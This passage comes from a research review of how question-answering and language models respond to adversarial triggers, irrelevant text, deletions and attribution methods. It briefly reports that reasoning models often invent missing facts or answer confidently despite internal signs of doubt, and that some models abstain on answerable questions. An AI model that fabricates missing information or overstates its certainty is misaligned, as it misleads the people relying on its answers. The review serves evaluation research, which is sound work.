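Ye and colleagues object that nobody knows what to expect of a model given nonsense, and this objection applies strongly to AddAny. AddAny's examples are valid and close to the originals, but its search tailors each string to one passage and one model, and most of the effect disappears when the string is used on another model.

The effect of universal triggers is harder to dismiss as an accident of wording in one passage. If one string redirects the model's answers to nearly half of several hundred unrelated questions, and still does so with a different date inside it, the model must be following some general rule.

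But the model doesn't necessarily use a general rule on ordinary text. It could react consistently to stray semicolons and repeated question words in a way that never matters when it reads an article. The inference needs support from more natural inputs, and type matching has some. A bare date at the start of a paragraph, which is odd but not gibberish, worked on 28.6% of "when" questions. AddSent's grammatical distractors, which contain a fake answer of the right type, also drew models away from the real answer.

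The "why" trigger has much less support. Its target alone had almost no effect, and shuffling the words before the target nearly eliminated the trigger's effect. For "why" questions, BiDAF may have learned something narrower, such as treating whatever follows "because" as an explanation.

Triggers are therefore better at suggesting a rule than at proving that the model relies on it. They are also weak evidence of how often the rule causes mistakes on ordinary passages, because they come from a search for the worst case.

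### Meaningless and irrelevant text in current models

Newer studies mostly use random filler or irrelevant sentences instead of optimized strings, and many test mathematics or fact retrieval. They suggest that meaningless text is often harmless when it isn't optimized.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a long input and asked for the code. Qwen2.5 1.5B was at least 96% accurate when the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, even with 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Filling the same space with other statements in the same format lowered its accuracy to between 11% and 21%.

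Most of that loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. Even a careful reader couldn't tell which code was right, so inputs with such statements are not valid examples. Accuracy was at least 97% on inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens where no other statement mentioned the river. The result about random filler is more useful here, although it comes from one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters.

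Blank space can be worse than random words. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put 30,000 tokens of it between the information a model needed and the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o lost 1 point, Gemini lost 3.9 and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6. On school mathematics, Gemini gained 6.2 points. (Claude's results on two other tasks are identical in every column, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

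Du and colleagues attribute the losses to length itself, but Liu found otherwise on a smaller scale. About 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's MMLU accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Long runs of spaces are probably rarer in training data than jumbled words, which would make them the less familiar input.

Coherent but irrelevant text can also do more harm than Liu's filler. On one of Lee and colleagues' question-answering sets, adding a random document lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 70% to 41%, while a distractor written for the question lowered it only to 63.3%. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta got 43% of reasoning steps right on mathematics problems with one irrelevant statement and 19% on problems with fifteen.

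Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, came closer to universal triggers. Their program searched for additions that made DeepSeek-V3 fail at mathematics, and they picked three that could follow any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175. They then tested DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, on 225 problems.

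They claim in their abstract that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but it had no effect in their results for R1. The savings advice multiplied the error rate by 1.7 and the suggested number doubled it, though the number is more a misleading hint than an irrelevant remark. The headline rise from 1.5% to 4.5% counts a problem if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. Three independent attempts, each with a 1.5% error rate, would produce at least one wrong answer 4.4% of the time, so much of the increase may come from trying three times.

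Meaningless text can even improve scores. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports better results on mathematics when meaningless tokens are inserted between the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the question. Inserting such tokens at the end of the input reduced accuracy to zero because the model repeated them.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest recent equivalent to the 2019 experiment in *Spurious Prompts*. They searched for system prompts that would make a model choose option A on every question of a science exam. The prompts were either readable text about something else or gibberish with just enough English to set the answer format. With readable prompts, Qwen3.5 27B chose A 99.7% of the time, more often than when told outright to pick the first answer (92.2%). With gibberish, it chose A 56.7% of the time.

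If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that ignored the prompt and answered well would choose A about a quarter of the time. The 56.7% with gibberish is therefore a considerable increase, although Batorski and colleagues describe the gibberish as a failure. The readable prompts also had an advantage, because the program that wrote them had instructions to use themes of being first.

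Models learn to give system prompts special weight that they don't give passages. None of these studies puts a fixed answer in a string and optimizes that string over many passages, so they don't show whether current models still match answers by type, as BiDAF did.

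## Deleting parts of the question or the passage

If a model still answers a question correctly after a tester deletes the passage, the answer must have come from somewhere else, such as the wording of the question, the list of options or the model's memory. Deletion tests rest on this inference. It works well when testers delete whole passages but less well when they delete single words, because a question with most of its words missing is nearly as odd as the nonsense strings in the previous section.

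### Only the question or only the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on datasets in which either the question or the passage was useless. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a random question. For the question-only version, they randomized the passage, and if the answer had to come from the passage, they scattered the possible answers among random words.

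| Dataset | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names (accuracy) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| CNN (accuracy) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (accuracy) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the first three datasets, the question is a sentence with a word or name missing. Guessing would score 10% on the children's books, which have ten options per question, and about 30% on Who-did-What, which has 3.5 on average. Models did much better when given only the question or only the passage. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models memorized facts about particular people. The CNN dataset hides the names to prevent this, and models had more need of both the question and the passage on it.

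A small gap between the columns can also mean that the model is weak. Kaushik and Lipton tested an older design, a key-value memory network, on the same children's books. It scored 35.0% on missing names with the story and 29.1% without it. The stronger model in the table gained 24 points from the story, so the older model's small gain shows that it used the story poorly, not that the story was irrelevant.

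They describe SQuAD as unusually carefully designed. Models score low on it when either the question or the passage is deleted, which shows that a model needs something from both, but it might need very little of either.

Deleting the passage largely tests what a language model remembers. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that automated systems did significantly better than chance with part of the passage or none of it, which they attribute to world knowledge. Using invented material reduces this problem. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) asked two models about a fictional world called Aventuria. Without the supplied text, their answers got average ratings of 1.2 to 1.3, close to the minimum. But a fictional setting doesn't guarantee that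 the material is new to the model. The larger model filled its wrong answers with names from elsewhere in Aventuria, so it had apparently read about that world.

### Keeping a few words, or jumbling them

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, kept the passage intact but cut each question to its first few words. On SQuAD, BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with only the first. Some questions can be answered from the first word alone, such as "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?", because the passage contains only one date, November 2014.

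They also looked for the sentence in each passage that shares the most words with the question. In SQuAD, this sentence contained the answer 76.3% of the time. On those questions, deleting the rest of the passage raised BiDAF's F1 from 80.6 to 82.8. When the passages included Jia and Liang's distractors, the same deletion raised F1 from 58.2 to 81.1, presumably because it usually removed the distractor.

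Sugawara and colleagues used both tests to filter out easy questions, which left 15.7% of SQuAD. BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on those questions, and they conclude that researchers may have overestimated recent progress. The filter itself explains some of the low score, because it removes questions that the same model could answer from two words. On MCTest, a set of stories with four options per question, the model scored 4.3% on the hard questions. Guessing would give 25%, so the low score must come largely from the filter.

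In a larger study, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, matched twelve reading skills with twelve ways of altering the input. To see whether a question requires grammar, for example, a program shuffles the words within each sentence. They then apply one rule:

If f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, then x is solvable without skill s.

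Here f is a model, x is a question with its passage, y is the right answer, and σ is the alteration that removes what skill s would need. If even one model still gives y after the alteration, that supports the claim that the dataset's question can be answered without s. When the alteration removes grammar, for example, success doesn't show that the model ignores grammar in the intact passage, because it may use grammar whenever it can. A failure on the altered version is little evidence about the dataset, since another model might succeed.

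Across ten datasets, a large BERT model kept 89.2% of its original score on average when function words, such as "the" and "of", were removed from the passage. It kept 78.5% when the words in each sentence were shuffled, and 95.4% when the order of the sentences was shuffled. Most of the questions BERT could answer therefore didn't strictly require grammar or an understanding of how one sentence follows from another.

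BERT had learned from normal text, so the altered passages were also unfamiliar. Sugawara and colleagues checked how much this mattered by training it on altered passages too. These are the F1 scores on SQuAD, where BERT originally scored 91.5:

| Passage | Trained on normal text | Trained on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Function words removed | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 62.1 | 82.4 |
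| All words shuffled | 35.9 | 68.0 |

Shuffling all the words lowered performance by 55.6 points, and training on shuffled text recovered 32.1 of them. More than half of the loss can't be due to missing information, because the retrained model found that information in shuffled text. The recovery is probably a little inflated, because the program kept each answer in one piece by shuffling chunks of the same length as the answer. A passage with a five-word answer therefore kept many short phrases intact.

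A model can also answer correctly when given a passage that a person can't use. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions that BERT had answered correctly from RACE, a collection of English exams, and shuffled all the words in their passages. BERT still got 75% right, but a human annotator could find a reasonable basis for the answer in only 30%. They suspect that the answer options contain cues. Consistent with this, BERT chose the right RACE option 34.9% of the time when given neither the passage nor the question, compared with 25% for guessing.

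### Removing the least important word

Deletion can also help explain a single prediction. The usual measure is leave-one-out importance, the fall in a model's confidence when the tester removes one word:

importance of word xᵢ = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, y. If removing a word lowers this from 0.9 to 0.5, the word's importance is 0.4. Explanations normally highlight the words with the highest scores. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) looked at the words with the lowest scores instead. If these words are unimportant, removing them should leave the words that matter.

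Their method, input reduction, changes only the question:

1. Estimate the importance of every word. Feng and colleagues use the model's gradient for this, which is faster than removing each word in turn and selected the same words.
2. Remove the least important word.
3. If the model still gives exactly the same answer, repeat with the shorter question. Otherwise, restore the word and stop.

In one example, the passage says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model, DrQA, predicts the start and end of the answer separately, so it has two confidence values. It answers "Stanford University" at every step:

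| Question | Confidence (start, end) |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

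The first word removed is "Broncos", the only one that identifies the team. Without it, a reader could no longer choose between the two sites, but the model's confidence barely changes. For the start of the answer, the importance of "Broncos" is 0.90 − 0.92, or −0.02. The confidence falls by about half when "Where" is removed, although Feng and colleagues describe it as high throughout.

Letting the search explore several of the least important words at each step produced even shorter questions. It cut SQuAD questions from an average of about twelve words to 2.27 without changing the model's answer. For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

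Unlike the model, people did much worse with the reduced questions. On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, human F1 fell from 80.58 with the full questions to 31.72 with the reduced ones. Feng and colleagues also showed people a reduced question next to one with random words removed. People preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time, so the remaining words looked almost random to them.

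The fixed deletions described earlier contradict the idea that models ignore nearly all of the question. BiDAF's F1 was 14.9 with only the first word of the question, and BERT's was 15.2 with only the question word and 12.0 with no question. Input reduction gives different results because it chooses which words to delete separately for each question and accepts only cuts that preserve the answer. It shows that the model can usually give the same answer from some tiny fragment of the question, but not that the model relied on that fragment when it read the full question.

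The confidence is still a fault, since a model should be less sure of its answer when the question is only "did". Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a model for giving the recorded answer a high probability and never for being uncertain. They also found that importance scores are unstable. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" ranked as the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after the search removed only one other word.

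As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum covers normal questions and rewards correct answers. The second covers reduced questions, x̃, and rewards entropy, H, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

After this training, reduced SQuAD questions averaged 4.97 words, and the model's accuracy on normal questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened questions didn't have this effect. Human F1 on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below the 80.58 for full questions. The reduced questions made more sense than before, but often still lacked information a reader needs.

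### Lost information or a strange input?

When the Broncos question loses "Where", the model may become less confident because it relied on that word, or because it was never trained on a question like "did practice Super?" Leave-one-out importance can't separate the two. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, attribute the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers. Hooker and colleagues remove the pixels rated most important from both the training and test images, then retrain the model so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. The recovery on shuffled SQuAD passages suggests that unfamiliarity can account for much of the effect of altering an input.

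Hase and colleagues don't think this objection works for a single trained model. They argue that if the tester removes some words and the prediction changes, the removal caused the change. A model that had trained on such inputs would be a different model, and its behaviour wouldn't explain the first one's.

Hase and colleagues prefer an argument about what people expect from an explanation. People take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a model to label single words as positive or negative, then measures importance by replacing each word with a blank placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the model's response to it depends largely on the model's random starting values and on settings its designer chose. Every importance score then depends on that response. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned",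 a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the explanations convey something other than what people think they convey.

This is convincing for the single-word example, where the data contains no information about the placeholder. A question with one word missing is much closer to normal text, so chance should matter less. Hase and colleagues leave for future work how much these factors influence explanations in practice.

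Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of each training example with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random and the original answer kept. It lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points on a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing a word from a normally trained model's input. Hiding words from the model's attention or replacing them with a placeholder lowered accuracy the least. Cutting them out, as Feng and colleagues did, was up to about 5 points worse. Averaging over likely replacement words produces the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are less familiar to the model.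 But a likely replacement can change what a sentence means, so some of those errors may be reasonable responses to a different sentence.

Two of their datasets, BoolQ and MultiRC, test reading comprehension. On these, they measured how far a model's confidence fell after they removed the words that their best search method had marked as important:

| Dataset | Normal training | Counterfactual Training |
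|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72.8 points | 47.8 points |
| MultiRC | 40.0 points | 27.0 points |

About a third of the apparent importance disappeared. Hase and colleagues see this as evidence that strange inputs distort the scores, which is probably part of the explanation. But Counterfactual Training also rewards a model for giving the original answer when most of the passage is gone, even if the missing part contained the evidence. A model trained this way should stay more confident after deletions whether or not strange inputs distorted the scores.

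This is nearly the opposite of what Feng and colleagues trained for, and it would be undesirable in a system that should detect missing evidence. It also produces a different model, which is the objection Hase and colleagues raise to retraining. They defend their own method by arguing that a developer can use the new model for the task itself and then explain that model's predictions.

### When a model should decline to answer

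A shortened question often has no right answer. This problem is easier to fix with language models, because they can reply that something is missing, and testers can count that as correct.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, which together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. To make three of the datasets, they deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A problem about someone's wages might become just "How much did she earn in total?" Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining.

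Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did so at nearly the same rate. Training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, with declines even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognizing an unsolvable problem but fail to abstain.

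The 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models, each compared with the model it was built from. Giving OpenAI's o1 more reasoning effort had mixed effects. The language model that graded the answers agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences aren't reliable. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models and found that reasoning made one Qwen model worse at abstaining and another better, so the harm doesn't seem inevitable. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

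Cutting the start off a mathematics problem is artificial, although people do leave out essential facts. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention its weight. Deleting the whole passage that contains the answer is more realistic, because nothing in the remaining input is ungrammatical or strange, and search systems can produce the same input by accident. If a system gives a language model the ten passages that best match a question, and the one with the answer ranks eleventh or was never in the collection, the model receives ten ordinary passages that don't answer the question.

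In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in systems of that kind. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 115 human-labelled examples by this definition with 93% accuracy.

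By this measure, 55.4% of the examples from MuSiQue had insufficient context, although Joren and colleagues used only the questions that the dataset marks as answerable. They cut each context to 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made practically no difference. Either MuSiQue's passages omit more of the necessary information than its creators intended, or Gemini's ratings were too strict.

Models abstained less when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some decrease is desirable, since the documents often contain the answer, but when the context was insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

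The models tested by Joren and colleagues also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and sometimes the documents supplied one fact missing from the model's memory. A rule to abstain whenever the context is insufficient would discard these correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer to predict which answers would be wrong. Withholding the answers predicted to be wrong raised accuracy on the remaining answers by 2% to 10%, though for one model on MuSiQue, including the label did not help.

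*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows that a strict instruction can stop a model from answering questions it could otherwise get right. A model told to answer only from the supplied text received three true but off-topic passages, and it abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, including which team Colin Kaepernick played for. The abstentions were not reading failures, because the instruction required them.

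Models also sometimes abstain when the text contains the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of answerable questions, Llama 3.1 8B on 21.3%, and Qwen3 235B on 12.0%. Abstention scores therefore need to be accompanied by scores on answerable questions.

How often a model abstains after a deletion also depends on the passages that remain. In a test of legal questions, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removed the supporting passage and everything else on its topic, then filled the space in several ways. The refusal rate was 95.0% with random passages, but it varied sharply with the search method that chose the replacements. The paper attributes the high rates to obviously unrelated passages. A real search system returns passages that resemble the question, so filling the gap with random text will probably overestimate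 how often a deployed model abstains.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests whether small models answer when they should and abstain when they should, using answer-free passages that its search system had ranked highly. In one version of each question, three of the five passages still support the answer, so a model that abstains whenever it sees something irrelevant fails. Another version replaces the answer in a supporting passage with a plausible wrong one, and the model is expected to abstain. This requirement is questionable, because the altered passage is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition and the other four passages don't contain the real answer. Unless the swap leaves a contradiction in the text, a model can detect it only from memory.

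## Interpolated inputs and whether explanations predict behaviour

Integrated gradients use interpolated inputs instead of deleting words. The method tracks the model's output as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real one, and adds up how much each word changed the output. These totals, called attributions, explain one prediction. They don't measure accuracy, because an input halfway between a blank and a real question has no right answer, and the method explains wrong predictions in the same way as right ones.

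The scores are still relevant to how a model reads, because people treat them as predictions. If the word "documentary" has a high score, most readers will expect changing it to change the model's answer, and a tester can check whether it does.

### From a blank input to the real one

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. It needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images they use a black picture. For text they set all the numbers that represent each word to zero. The score for each number is

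IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the probability of the model's answer, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and xᵢ is one of the numbers in x. The derivative is the slope of F with respect to that number at one point on the path, and the integral averages the slope over the whole path. The score is the number's change from baseline to real input multiplied by the average slope. In practice, a program averages the slope at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points.

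Suppose again that "Oban" is (0.8, −0.2) and the blank is (0, 0). If the average slopes are 0.5 and −1, the two scores are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and −0.2 × −1 = 0.2, and the word's attribution is their sum, 0.6.

The scores always add up to the change in output:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on the real input and 0.1 on the blank one, the scores sum to the difference, 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and advise developers to use it to check that they have averaged over enough points.

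The slope at the real input is simpler to compute than integrated gradients, but it can miss a word that matters. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x looks irrelevant, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients average the slope along the path from x = 0 to x = 2, which includes the stretch where the output rises. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output.

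### Two toy models with the same scores

Let x₁ be 1 if a passage describes the first film as a documentary and 0 otherwise, and define x₂ the same way for the second film. One model answers "yes" only if the passage describes both films as documentaries, so F = x₁x₂. Another answers "yes" if the passage describes at least one of them as a documentary, so F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

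On the straight path, x₁ and x₂ both equal α. In the first model, the slope for x₁ is x₂, which equals α and averages ½. In the second, it is 1 − x₂, which equals 1 − α and also averages ½. The slope for x₂ also averages ½ in both models.

| | F = x₁x₂ | F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words, one word, neither | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
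| Deletion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

Integrated gradients can't distinguish a model that needs both words from a model for which either word is enough. Deletion gives scores of 1 and 1 for the first model and 0 and 0 for the second, but these scores don't show how the words interact. F = x₁ + x₂, where each word adds 1 regardless of the other, would also give 1 and 1, and a model that ignores both words would also give 0 and 0.

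The last row measures the interaction directly, as F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0). It is positive when the words have more effect together than separately and negative when one makes the other redundant. Such a score for a pair of words is called a pairwise attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions, and *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends it to pairs. Pairs are a natural unit for reading comprehension because the task is largely to match words in a question with words in a passage.

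The scores also depend on the path. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ rises, the first model's output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ scores 1 and x₁ scores 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, of all single paths, only the straight one always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role. That is a good reason to prefer the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still relies on assumptions, because each proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

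### Points on the path that match no text

Sundararajan and colleagues admit that an all-zero vector isn't a valid input to a text model, whereas a black picture is a valid image. They defend using it because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. The other points on the path have the same problem. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, point out that a slightly altered picture is still a picture, but there is no text between one word and another. Any point that isn't a real word has zero probability of occurring, so a model's behaviour there may be unrelated to its behaviour on text.

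Instead of deleting a word, Harbecke and Alt replace it with likely alternatives sampled from a language model and measure how far the prediction falls on average. In the film review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", replacing "forced" with "beautiful" or "sweet" made a RoBERTa model classify the review as positive, so "forced" counts as important. Across three sentence-classification tasks, the resulting scores correlated at only 0.15 to 0.35 with integrated gradients and 0.25 to 0.60 with plain deletion. The low correlations show that the methods disagree, but not which one is right, and Harbecke and Alt say there is no general way to evaluate explanations.

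Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, kept the path but bent it towards real words:

1. Start at the real word and look at its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Pick a neighbour that already lies roughly between the word and the blank.
3. Adjust any of its numbers that fall outside that range, and use the result as the next point.
4. Repeat from that neighbour for a set number of steps.

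On a set of film reviews, this cut the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest real word from 0.67 to 0.44 for RoBERTa and from 0.30 to 0.17 for BERT, but most of the points still aren't words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) raises the further problem that the new path can pass through sentences with a different meaning from the original.

Sanyal and Ren compared the two paths on three models and three sets of reviews. In seven of the nine combinations of model and review set, at least one of their two ways of picking neighbours beat integrated gradients on all three quality measures. But all three measures remove words or keep only a few, so Sanyal and Ren tested a method meant to avoid one kind of unfamiliar input by using another kind. Hase and colleagues, who also scored explanations by deletion, found that neither integrated gradients nor LIME (a deletion-based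 method described below) consistently beat a random search for important words given the same amount of computation.

### Using the scores to write harder questions

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to choose which edits to try, then measured accuracy on the edited questions. Their baseline blanked only the question and kept the image, table or passage, so the method assigned attribution only to words in the question.

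Their question edits tested models that read images and tables. One image question asks how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building are, and the model correctly answers "very". The word "symmetrical" had a low score, and the model still answered "very" when they changed it to "spherical". They also replaced the subjects of questions with nouns that usually got low scores, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

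They also added empty phrases made of words that tended to get high attribution scores. Putting "in not a lot of words" in front of every question lowered the image model's accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%, while "answer this", whose words had low scores, lowered it only to 55.7%. The abstract gives a larger drop, to 19%, because it counts a question as wrong if any of three phrases led to a wrong answer. Three control phrases, counted the same way, lowered accuracy to 46.9%. By the same measure, the table model's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% with four high-scoring phrases and to 27.1% with the controls. Empty phrases don't change the right answer, so these are valid examples, and the comparison with the controls suggests that the attributions had identified words that influenced the models' answers.

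On SQuAD, Mudrakarta and colleagues used the scores to explain when AddSent's distractors work, not to edit the questions. They took 1,000 cases that a model had answered correctly without a distractor and split them by whether the distractor left out a noun or adjective that had a high score in the question. Distractors that left out such a word fooled the model 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" didn't fool the model, but it did once "Melfi" replaced "Bracco".

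A distractor that keeps the important words also tends to share more words with the question, so word overlap alone may explain some of this difference. Mudrakarta and colleagues show five failed distractors that worked after they restored high-scoring words. They also moved three of the five to the front of the passage, which may have helped.

### Predicting an answer without running the edit

Ye and colleagues turned this idea into a test of the explanations. Their study asks whether attributions for one unedited example reveal how the model will behave on edited versions of it. The procedure is as follows:

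1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "it compares the two films' genres".
2. Write realistic edits that would expose a model for which the hypothesis is false, run the model on them, and record a label, z. It is 1 if the model behaves as the hypothesis predicts and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Using only the attributions for the original example, compute a number, f, for the importance of the relevant words. Predict z = 1 if f is above a threshold.

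Simulation accuracy is the share of correct predictions. In the documentary example, the model answers "yes" even when both films are romances, so it isn't comparing the two mentions of "documentary". Integrated gradients gave both mentions high scores, so a reader would assume that it was. Ye and colleagues' own method gave the word little weight. Its explanation looked less sensible but predicted the model's behaviour correctly.

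Ye and colleagues ran the test on three sets of questions. The first has 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA. One asks whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany, and the passage describes one as German and the other as French. Putting each nationality in each position gives four versions of the passage, which they call a neighbourhood. The label is 1 if the model changes its answer at least once, and f is the total importance of the two edited words. The RoBERTa model changed its answer in 26 of the 50 neighbourhoods. In the other 24, it gave the same answer to all four versions, though the right answer varies. Since a single change is enough for a label of 1, even the 26 may include wrong answers.

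The second set has 50 bridge questions, each with two distractors that answer only the main part of the question. For example, the sentence about Hillary Clinton is a good answer to "What government position is held by the woman", the main part of one question. The label is 1 if the model keeps its answer, and f is the share of the question's total importance that falls on the main part. A high f suggests that the model ignores the rest of the question and is easy to mislead, so here a high f predicts a label of 0. The distractors changed the model's answer on 28 of the 50 questions.

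The third set is the 276 adversarial SQuAD questions, each labelled 1 if the model resists every distractor. Here f is the importance of the names and numbers in the question. For a question about which Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50, these are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50".

### Attributing a prediction to attention, one layer at a time

The method that did best interpolates the model's attention weights instead of its input. In each layer of a model such as RoBERTa, these weights set how much each word draws on every other word. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) applies integrated gradients to the weights, raising them all together from zero to their real values. Each weight links two words, so the method gives attributions for pairs of words.

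Ye and colleagues saw a flaw in raising all the weights at once. The weights in higher layers normally depend on what happens in lower ones, and forcing them all to preset values may distort the slopes. They therefore change one layer at a time:

ATTR(Aᵢ) = Aᵢ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F/ᵢ(D, αAᵢ)/∂Aᵢ dα

Aᵢ is the table of attention weights in layer i, D is the input text, and F/ᵢ is the model with only that layer's weights altered, while the other layers compute theirs as usual. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two tables. If the weight between "both" and "documentary" is 0.3 and its average slope is 0.5, the pair scores 0.15 in that layer. A pair's attribution is the sum of its scores across all layers. For the yes/no questions, f is the sum of the attributions of all pairs that include an edited word.

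The study compared this with several other methods. LIME and SHAP remove words from the input in many combinations and fit a simple weighted sum to the model's responses. DiffMask learns which words it can hide without changing the answer. Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, scores interactions between words and hides nearly all of the input to do so. These are the simulation accuracies, in percent:

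| Method | Yes/no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner label | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
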